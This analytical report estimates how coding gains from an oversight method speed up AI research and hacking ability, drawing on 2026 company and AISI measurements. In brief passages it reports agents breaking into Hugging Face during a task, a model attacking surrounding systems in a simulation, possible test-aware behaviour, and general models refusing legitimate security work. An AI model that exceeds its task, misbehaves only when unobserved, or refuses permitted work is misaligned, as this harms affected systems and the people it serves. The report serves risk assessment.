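Suppose a team wants to know whether a new training method makes a small language model better at arithmetic. The team has to choose this question over others and decide which models to compare. Someone writes code to prepare the data, train the models and score their answers. Training takes two days on a cluster of chips, and a few runs crash. Someone then works out whether the difference in scores is real and tells colleagues, who argue about what to try next.

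Better coding most speeds up writing the program for an experiment. It also helps when a run crashes, since an agent that can read the program can often find the fault, and when writing the script that plots the results. It does not make the chips faster, and it does little to show whether the research question was worth asking.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) sorts the work of OpenAI's own agents by research phase, using an Epoch AI scheme that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January 2026 the agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they did more of every kind of work, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during the year, and one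 team stopped holding them. Coding skill therefore already speeds up some research work besides writing code, but hardly any high-level planning.

### The limit set by the other steps

Let *c* be the share of researchers' working time, as it would be without AI, that goes on work AI coding skill speeds up. Let *s* be the number of times faster that work becomes. In a project that would take one month without AI, the other steps still take 1 − *c* months and the coding takes *c*/*s* months. Dividing the original month by the new total gives

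research speed = 1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. However fast coding becomes, research speed can never exceed 1/(1 − *c*).

The example below uses assumed numbers, not measurements. In it, AI already makes coding three times as fast, and an oversight method raises this to 3.3 times, a gain of 10%.

| | *c* = 0.4 | *c* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Research speed with coding 3 times as fast | 1.364 | 1.875 |
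| Research speed with coding 3.3 times as fast | 1.387 | 1.953 |
| Gain in research speed | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Extra progress in a year | About 6 days | About 15 days |
| Research speed if coding took no time at all | 1.67 | 3.33 |

The 10% gain in coding speed becomes a smaller gain in research speed because coding that is already three times as fast takes up much less of researchers' time. When *c* is 0.4, coding falls to 18% of their time, so speeding it up by another tenth saves little. Further gains save even less. With the same *c*, another 10% gain, from 10 to 11 times as fast, speeds up research by only 0.6%, or two days a year.

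Anthropic says it has run into this limit. As its engineers produced more code, human review became a bottleneck, and staff working with AI came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

But *c* can change too. If better coding lets agents take over another part of the work, such as restarting crashed runs, AI speeds up a larger share of it. Raising *c* from 0.4 to 0.5, with *s* still at 3, makes research 10% faster, which adds more than a month's worth of research a year. Making agents 10% faster at what they already do has about a sixth of that effect. OpenAI's figures on troubleshooting suggest that agents are taking on new tasks, so a calculation with a fixed *c* probably understates the long-run effect of coding skill.

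### What AI companies report about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most detailed figures, all about their own staff and models. Anthropic's figures come from its June 2026 essay on AI building AI, an August risk report that Benzinga covered in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September.

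| Company | Self-reported figure | Period | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code | May 2026 | Lines added to the production codebase that Anthropic can attribute to Claude |
| Anthropic | 8 times as much code per engineer per day as in 2024 | April–June 2026 | Lines merged, whatever their quality |
| Anthropic | 4 times as much output | March 2026 | Median guess of 130 research staff about their own output, compared with having no AI |
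| Anthropic | Claude leads 26% of AI research and development | August 2026 | Work in which Claude does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| Anthropic | Research significantly faster, but not believed to be twice as fast | August 2026 | The company's judgement of its AI research as a whole |
| OpenAI | 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday | Mid-August 2026 | Running time of all agents in the research organisation, in eight-hour days |
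| OpenAI | People intervened in over half of successful tasks | January–July 2026 | Tasks that would take a person four to eight hours |

The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of speed, because an engineer whose agent writes every line may still spend most of the day specifying and checking the work. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years, but the fixes, though useful, did not make any research project finish four years sooner.

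Anthropic based the 26% figure on a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude "leads" at AL4 and "collaborates" at AL3, where it does large chunks of the work under close direction. The 26% is the share of work at AL4, up from below 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August, and none was at AL5. Anthropic built the index from internal records that included Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's own work carries risks, as Business Today reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Even if every rating is right, the index doesn't measure how long the work takes.

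Anthropic's judgement that its research is not yet twice as fast comes closest to what the formula calculates. It is compatible with the fourfold survey estimate if staff were thinking only of the work that AI helps with. When *s* is 4, research as a whole is less than twice as fast if *c* is below two-thirds. Staff may also have overestimated their output, and Anthropic thinks the true figure in March was somewhat lower than fourfold.

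OpenAI's 3.1 agent workdays do not equal 3.1 extra researchers, because agents need steering and some of their work fails. Each researcher who runs experiments ran more of them in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown. OpenAI says that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these measures of activity.

Two of Anthropic's tests show that models' performance depends heavily on the kind of task. In one, a model speeds up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. The other test measures how well models choose the next step in research. Anthropic found 129 moments at which its researchers had taken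 a wrong turn and asked models to suggest a better step. An AI judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move had been a good one, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic's safety researchers seem to rely on AI agents more heavily than their colleagues do. According to the company, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research and development in a sample week in July, but about 12% of the portion used for research driven by AI. These figures bear on whether safety teams share in the speed-up, but they don't measure how much faster either group works.

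### Trials with software developers

Outside measurements of developers are scarcer and older. In a randomised trial by METR with tools from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. The developers and outside experts had greatly overestimated how much it would help. The tools have changed so much since then that the result is mainly of historical interest.

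METR began a new experiment with a larger group in August 2025. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers these data unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to decline, which would make the measured speed-up too small. METR concluded, as quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

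Surveys avoid this selection problem but depend on people's guesses. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. METR itself doubts such answers. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated replies. The review also criticises the risk report for overlooking that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI systems fully automate it.

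If AI helps less than the companies' surveys suggest, a further coding gain matters more, because coding still takes up much of researchers' time. If AI makes coding only 1.2 times as fast, roughly what a time saving of 18% implies, then with *c* at 0.4 the same 10% gain would speed up research by 3.4% instead of 1.7%.

### Agents given a whole research question

Tests with a fixed score leave out much of what researchers do. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting changes in the kind of data a model is given. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional chips to answer each question and write a paper. The original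 authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that errors would leave the agents stuck. People patched a fault in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing.

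The research failed for reasons other than coding, so a slightly better programmer would probably have received the same two scores. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, inconclusive tests, and both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the design of the experiments, the agents added caveats to their claims but did not change the design.

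Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the questions. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, had nearly all the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions like these. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, as developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Agents that cannot write an original paper could still greatly speed up that kind of work.

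The study also suggests a more direct way for oversight research to speed up AI progress. The agents' own review step never accepted their drafts, and it identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI judge of research could supply the reward signal for training AI to do better research. They can't tell whether this review step was reliable enough, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

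### How feedback could enlarge a gain

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the loop between better models and faster research by multiplying three quantities:

loop strength = return to research × extra research per index point × index points per gain in efficiency

The return to research, which Chan, Winter and colleagues call *r*, is here the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. A more efficient algorithm reaches the same capability with less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues set this return at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They also estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. There is almost no direct evidence for the middle quantity, the increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher.

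When the loop strength exceeds 1, progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips. With the other two values fixed, the loop strength reaches 1 when each index point adds about 15% more research. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff survey suggests that AI made researchers four times as productive over that period. If so, each point added about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4), and the loop strength is about 9/15, or 0.6.

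At that strength, the 1.7% gain from the worked example leads to a further gain of 1.0% through better models, then another of 0.6%, and so on:

1.7% × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 1.7% / (1 − 0.6) ≈ 4.2%

In this model the lead levels off instead of growing by six days every year, because new ideas become harder to find. Researchers who are permanently 1.7% more productive end up with algorithms that are 1.7% more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, their total lead is five or six days. Feedback lengthens the lead to about two weeks, or about five weeks when *c* is 0.7.

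The loop strength of 0.6 is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely an overestimate, and note that research output rises less than the speed at which people do their own tasks. If Anthropic's research as a whole is less than twice as fast, each of the 16 points added less than 4.4% to its speed. The strength would then be below 0.3, and feedback would enlarge a gain by less than 50%.

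Other assumptions imply a stronger feedback loop. The returns of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan, Winter and colleagues cited would lower the requirement from 15% per point to between 13% and 8%, and 8% is just below the 9% estimate. An average over 16 points also doesn't show any recent increase. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that better models have recently become much more useful to researchers. A small gain matters more as the loop gets stronger. At a strength of 0.9, feedback would multiply the gain by ten, and the lead of five or six days would become about eight weeks.

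Better models also take time to speed up research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts for a delay between an improvement in capability and the resulting gain in research productivity. A company has to train the better model, check it and get its researchers to use it before the next round of improvement can begin, so a long delay could spread the extra progress over years.

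AI may also improve only some of the algorithms that a model depends on. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the computation. If AI nearly eliminates the computation needed for one, the total falls only by about half, for the same reason that faster coding has a limited effect on a whole project. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI progress to come in spurts, which end when the parts that AI cannot improve account for most of the computation.

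### How scarce chips could shrink it

The worked example assumes that researchers who finish their code sooner can run more experiments. Experiments also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on final training runs. Most of the rest went on experiments. If the chips are already fully used, faster coding only means that more experiments are waiting to run.

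The size of this effect depends on how well extra work by researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Economists often assume that research effort responds to each input in proportion to its share of spending. Researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models, according to a 2024 estimate. On these figures, a 1.7% gain in researchers' productivity with the same chips raises research effort by 0.6%, which reduces the six days a year to two. The 15 days in the other case become five. If extra work can't make up for missing chips at all, the gain is zero. A study that tried to measure how far researchers' work and chips can replace each other was inconclusive.

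An episode at OpenAI suggests that its researchers could use more chips than they have. On 7 August 2026 the company restricted its newest model, Astra, to more secure systems because the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI also mentions anecdotal reports of researchers finding other uses for the freed computing power.

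Better coding can also ease the chip shortage. A more efficient program runs the same experiment on fewer chips, and a critic that finds a bug before a run starts prevents wasted chip time. In the longer term, more capable models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, although Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower. Scarce chips therefore reduce the value of better coding, but probably by less than if it only helped people write programs faster.

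### What size of coding gain would matter

A 10% increase in research speed, about five weeks of extra progress a year, is a reasonable threshold for a gain that companies and governments should notice. If AI already makes coding three times as fast, reaching that threshold requires coding speed to double if *c* is 0.4, or to rise by a further 26% if *c* is 0.7.

The side effect measured so far is much smaller. Ruan and colleagues' smaller model gained 1.5 points from judging exercises, which raised its score by about 3%. If coding speed rose by the same percentage, research would be 0.6% to 1.4% faster, a gain of two to five days a year. If a company would otherwise have found an equivalent improvement three months later, it would gain only half a day to a little over a day in total. Feedback might double these figures, and a shortage of chips might cut them by two-thirds.

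The weakest step in this calculation is the conversion from test scores to speed, which nobody appears to have measured. A small rise in reliability can make a large difference on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single wrong step ruins the task, it has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. Raising its reliability to 99.5% doubles that length to 138 steps, so a researcher can hand over longer tasks, including some that people previously had to do themselves.

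Small gains can also add up across a field. Twenty improvements of 3% would nearly double coding speed if their effects didn't overlap. Together they would roughly reach the 10% threshold even with *c* at 0.4, though no single paper would come close to it.

Better coding speeds up AI research, but a gain of one or two points on short programming problems is too small to justify much caution for this reason alone. A method deserves more caution if it lets agents take over another tenth of researchers' work, which could speed up research as much as doubling their coding speed. Scores on short problems could easily fail to show such a gain.

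## How far better coding brings offensive cyber capability

A gain of one or two points in coding does little for AI research but could matter more for hacking, because one flaw in widely used software can expose many computers. The case for special caution depends on better coding making a model better at hacking. Hacking takes several skills, though, and coding training probably doesn't improve them all equally.

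### Four skills

The file-opening function lets through files from folders with names similar to the permitted one. To use this flaw, an attacker has to read and understand the program and notice that the check is faulty. The attacker then has to write an exploit, which is a reliable way of using the flaw to retrieve a file. If the file is only a way into a company's network, the attacker may have to work for days more while avoiding the company's security staff. The four skills are therefore reading code, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and carrying out a long operation.

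Coding training and critic training should both improve how well a model reads code, since a model can't repair or critique a program it doesn't understand. Critic training is the most directly relevant to finding flaws. But most bugs are not security flaws. A critic that learns from failed solutions to competition problems mainly learns why programs give wrong answers, whereas an insecure program may give the right answer to every ordinary request. CriticGPT did flag the file-opening function, but that is a single example.

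Writing an exploit is a kind of programming, and it is easy to check whether an exploit works, so practice at revising a program until it passes its tests should also help a model write exploits. Critic training probably adds less to offensive capability, unless the critic is trained to exploit the security flaws it reports. Researchers have a reason to train critics this way, because critics tend to report bugs that do not exist, and a working exploit is convincing evidence that a flaw is real.

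A long cyber operation requires planning, recovering from setbacks and evading detection. Training coding agents on long tasks probably helps with planning and recovery, but ordinary programming gives a model little practice at evasion. Test results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) fit this pattern. On short challenges run by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI systems for hacking ability, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% at evasion.

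A model can have the skills for the early stages of a cyberattack without those for the later stages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes models that could find flaws and build parts of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the charge of exaggeration

Anthropic attributes Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. This supports the link between coding and hacking, but coding is only one of the three causes it names, and the attribution does not establish how much each contributed. Outside tests are stronger evidence, because Anthropic gains commercially when people believe its models are powerful.

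The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, evaluated Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test skills in isolation, so AISI tests long operations with The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

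The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to.

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored similarly on many tests and its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews the public evidence and reaches one conclusion about writing exploits and a different one about finding flaws.

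For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Critics had seen little difference between the two models because some were looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, and because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

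The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Among 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free model use for this work, so the rise could reflect more searching rather than a better model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. But curl is heavily checked software, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners.

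Elsewhere, Mythos Preview seems to have done better because it raised fewer false alarms and rated the severity of flaws more accurately. Epoch AI thinks this advantage came partly from its skill at exploits, which let it check whether suspected flaws were real.

Critic training most directly improves a model's ability to find flaws, and AI models were apparently already good at this before they became much better at writing exploits. A slightly better critic may therefore help attackers find few flaws that they could not have found with existing tools and a larger budget. It would be more dangerous if it also learned to prove that the flaws it found were real.

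### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's models can be compared on all four skills. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) reported that Astra had made significant advances in coding by agents and in cybersecurity at the same time. Something similar had happened a year earlier, when OpenAI's score on a set of hacking challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% that November with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

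The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship. The figures for reading code come from the Astra system card. The figures for finding flaws and writing exploits come from OpenAI's launch results, as relayed by Penligent, a security vendor. The figures for long operations come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
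| Reading code | SRE-Bench: working out what a program does without its source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Finding a flaw | SEC-bench Pro: finding flaws in the software that runs code on web pages | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| Writing an exploit | ExploitGym: turning a known flaw into a working attack | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Carrying out a long operation | CyScenarioBench: completing an attack from start to finish | 27% | 59% |

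All four scores rose when OpenAI improved its general model. The score for finding flaws rose least, perhaps because Sol was already good at it, while the success rate on long operations more than doubled. These results fit the claim that general progress also improves hacking skill, but we can't tell from them how much better coding contributed, because Astra also improved at using computers, browsing and science.

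Some of the scores may also reflect memory. Astra scored 100% on another exploit test, ExploitBench, but in one case it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by recalling a different one that was already public. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on this version, and used two previously unreported flaws.

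OpenAI's security experts also had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, supervising it for safety but giving it no advice. After 29 hours, Astra produced a working attack on a copy of the browser that lacked some normal protections. It needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. Its attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy.

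Irregular's results are more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts may have used different targets or given the model more time, but the outside evidence of successful attacks on the best-protected systems is weaker than OpenAI's.

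### Why small gains can matter in long operations

Small gains in reliability compound over a long attack, just as they do over a long research task. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and Sol finished it in 7 of 10, according to OpenAI. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard, that a model succeeds at each with probability *p*, and that one failure ends the attempt. Then

chance of finishing = *p*³²

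Finishing two attempts in ten implies a *p* of about 95.1%, and finishing seven in ten implies a *p* of about 98.9%. Raising the success rate on each step by less than four percentage points therefore makes the model finish more than three times as often.

The best estimate is that oversight methods raise coding test scores by 1.5 points as a side effect. If that whole gain carried over to each step of an attack, a model like GPT-5.5 would finish the attack about 33% of the time instead of 20%. The 33% figure is probably far too high, because agents can often retry a failed step and many steps depend on something other than programming. Nobody appears to have measured how much a gain on short programming problems helps with any of the four hacking skills. Still, the calculation shows why a small change in coding scores is weak evidence that hacking ability has hardly changed.

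### The December 2026 test

AISI's next simulation, Zero Energy, was meant to be much harder. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. It has security controls that the earlier simulations lacked, and AISI did not plant a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

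On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had done so. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while Sol failed every time. The fastest run took five hours, the figure in Engadget's headline. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

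The models had an easier task than AISI intended because a mistake in the set-up gave them too much access to internal systems at the start. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI switched off one standard Windows protection for technical reasons, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. These conditions make the result poor evidence that a model could break into a well-run company.

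Other conditions make it an underestimate. AISI did not test how much a model could help a skilled human attacker, and it expects larger budgets or better supporting software to improve the results. It called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

The comparison between models is more informative than the absolute result, because Sol failed under conditions where both versions of Astra succeeded. AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulations. Building the tools required coding, but forming and testing hypotheses looks more like the research skill that AI companies also want for AI development. Coding alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the jump from Sol to Astra.

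### General skill and cyber training

OpenAI also sells versions of its models with extra training in cybersecurity, so the gain from that training can be compared with the gain from a better general model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) and Riley, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describe GPT-6 Cyber as a version of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 42.4% for Astra, a score also reported in The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

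| General model | ExploitGym score | Score of its cyber version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (June 2026) | 25.95% | 39.5% | 13.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 32.1% | 1.8 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 48.5% | 6.1 points |

Astra scored 12.1 points higher than Sol, and cyber training then added another 6.1. General improvement therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the rise from Sol to GPT-6 Cyber.

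The GPT-5.5 scores in Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* suggest a much larger effect of cyber training, but they come from an earlier version of the test. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber outscored GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym, yet its later published score is more than 7 points below GPT-5.5-Cyber's June score. Scores in different rows may therefore not be comparable. The 12.1-point gain is more reliable because both scores come from the same launch results.

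Another difficulty is that OpenAI trains these cyber versions to refuse fewer requests as well as to perform better. Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced security requests and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). If Astra refused some ExploitGym tasks, part of the 6.1 points could come from fewer refusals rather than greater skill. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cybersecurity tasks even where Astra doesn't refuse, so cyber training probably added some skill too.

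Cyber training did not improve results on every test. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. It also did worse than Sol on ExploitBench within the standard turn limit. OpenAI judged that the extra training had not brought GPT-5.6-Cyber to the Critical level. OpenAI's next general model then reached that level.

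These comparisons suggest that a company can produce a much better hacking model without setting out to build one. But they don't show how much hacking ability comes from coding. Astra's general training may have included security exercises, and it certainly covered much more than code. Also, no two models in the table differ only in oversight method.

In OpenAI's tests, the more skilled model was not more likely to misuse its skill. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while working on an assigned task, so a capable model can do damage without a malicious user. OpenAI later built a simulation that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their task. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra, the more skilled model, in none (*Path to Astra*, OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI still worries that a model may behave differently when it recognises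 a test.

### What a better critic does for defenders

Defenders can also use each of these skills, and finding flaws is probably the most useful to them. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla classified as high severity. In a statement quoted by Help Net Security, Firefox engineer Brian Grinstead said that the model found these flaws even after several generations of AI models had helped to strengthen the browser. These results suggest that AI tools will not run out of flaws to find in well-checked software as soon as the curl case suggested they might, although Firefox is a far larger program than curl.

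*OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on many servers. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. Sol had developed exploits for 166 flaws in July. The project cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, or roughly $1,300 per exploited flaw. Attackers with a similar model could presumably search for flaws at a similar price.

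Once a critic has pointed out the faulty check, a defender can repair the file-opening function, but an attacker still needs the skill to build a working exploit. Getting better only at finding flaws therefore helps defenders more than attackers, provided that defenders act on what they find. Getting better at writing exploits helps attackers directly, while defenders use exploits mainly to confirm that a flaw is real and decide what to fix first.

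The timing of a review also matters. A critic that checks new code before anyone installs it can remove a flaw before attackers can use it. Safety researchers mostly design critics for this kind of review. When a critic finds the same flaw in software that millions of people already run, the software's developer has to write a fix, publish it and wait for users to install it.

### Finding is faster than fixing

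It is unclear how many of the flaws in OpenAI's project now have fixes. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says the software's owners had patched all of them, but ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches and that other fixes were still in progress. The second account is more plausible because there were so many flaws. Help Net Security likewise says Mozilla had released fixes for many of the Firefox flaws, not all.

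AI can also write patches, but not always good ones. The Hacker News (2026) reports research in which capable models struggled to fix a flaw fully or introduced new flaws while doing so. Meanwhile, attackers use AI to turn newly announced flaws into exploits more quickly. Publishing a fix tells them where to look, so for each flaw

days of exposure after a fix = days until users install it − days until attackers have an exploit

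Suppose users take 30 days to install a fix. If attackers need 20 days to write an exploit, users are exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the exposure rises to 28 days. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes attackers pursue every published flaw, which they don't.

Leaving the flaw alone also puts users at risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that attackers would have found it themselves and used it for 300 days, an expected exposure of 30 days. Finding and fixing it then reduces expected exposure by only 2 days if users take 30 days to install the fix, but by 27 days if they take 5. If better models raise the attackers' chance of finding the flaw to 50%, the expected exposure from leaving it alone rises to 150 days, so defenders gain a great deal by finding it first, even when users are slow to install the fix.

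How much a better critic helps defenders therefore depends heavily on how fast users install fixes, which the critic does little to change. Epoch AI expects that if capabilities like those of Mythos were widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. Engadget reports that after the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take old systems offline and to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Some old systems no longer receive fixes, so a better critic would help attackers break into them and do almost nothing to help defenders protect them.

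### When defenders get the weaker model

Defenders also need to be able to use the critic. OpenAI and Anthropic reserve their most capable hacking models for approved customers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders find that general models refuse legitimate security work. In one test of exploits against remote systems, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra refused them all, even with the settings that OpenAI gives approved defenders. Before Astra's release, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards would hinder defenders more than it ultimately wanted.

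Some security researchers complain that these restrictions put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The complaint is partly justified, because open-weight models are not far behind the most capable ones. AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on a set of narrow hacking tasks as the most capable models released four months earlier. Defenders can use GLM-5.2 too, so the restrictions don't leave them with worse tools than attackers who rely on it. But the restrictions deprive many defenders of a few months' lead, which they could have used to find and fix flaws before attackers found them.

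## How to measure the side effects of a coding-focused oversight method

Safety researchers have tested their oversight methods on judging code and little else, so how much a particular method helps with AI research or hacking is still mostly a guess. Measuring this requires comparing two models that differ only in whether the method was used, on enough tasks to tell a small gain from chance. A general capability score or a single coding benchmark is much easier to obtain, but either can miss a gain in AI research or hacking ability.

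### Why one score is not enough

A general score dilutes a gain in one skill. Suppose a score is the average of 39 benchmarks, five of them on coding. A method that adds 2 points to each coding benchmark and nothing to the others raises the average by only a quarter of a point, which looks like no effect. The Epoch Capabilities Index is more sophisticated than an average, but it can also miss changes in one skill. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and the benchmarks that go into it, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96. For a benchmark with a correlation of 0.46, the index accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in scores.

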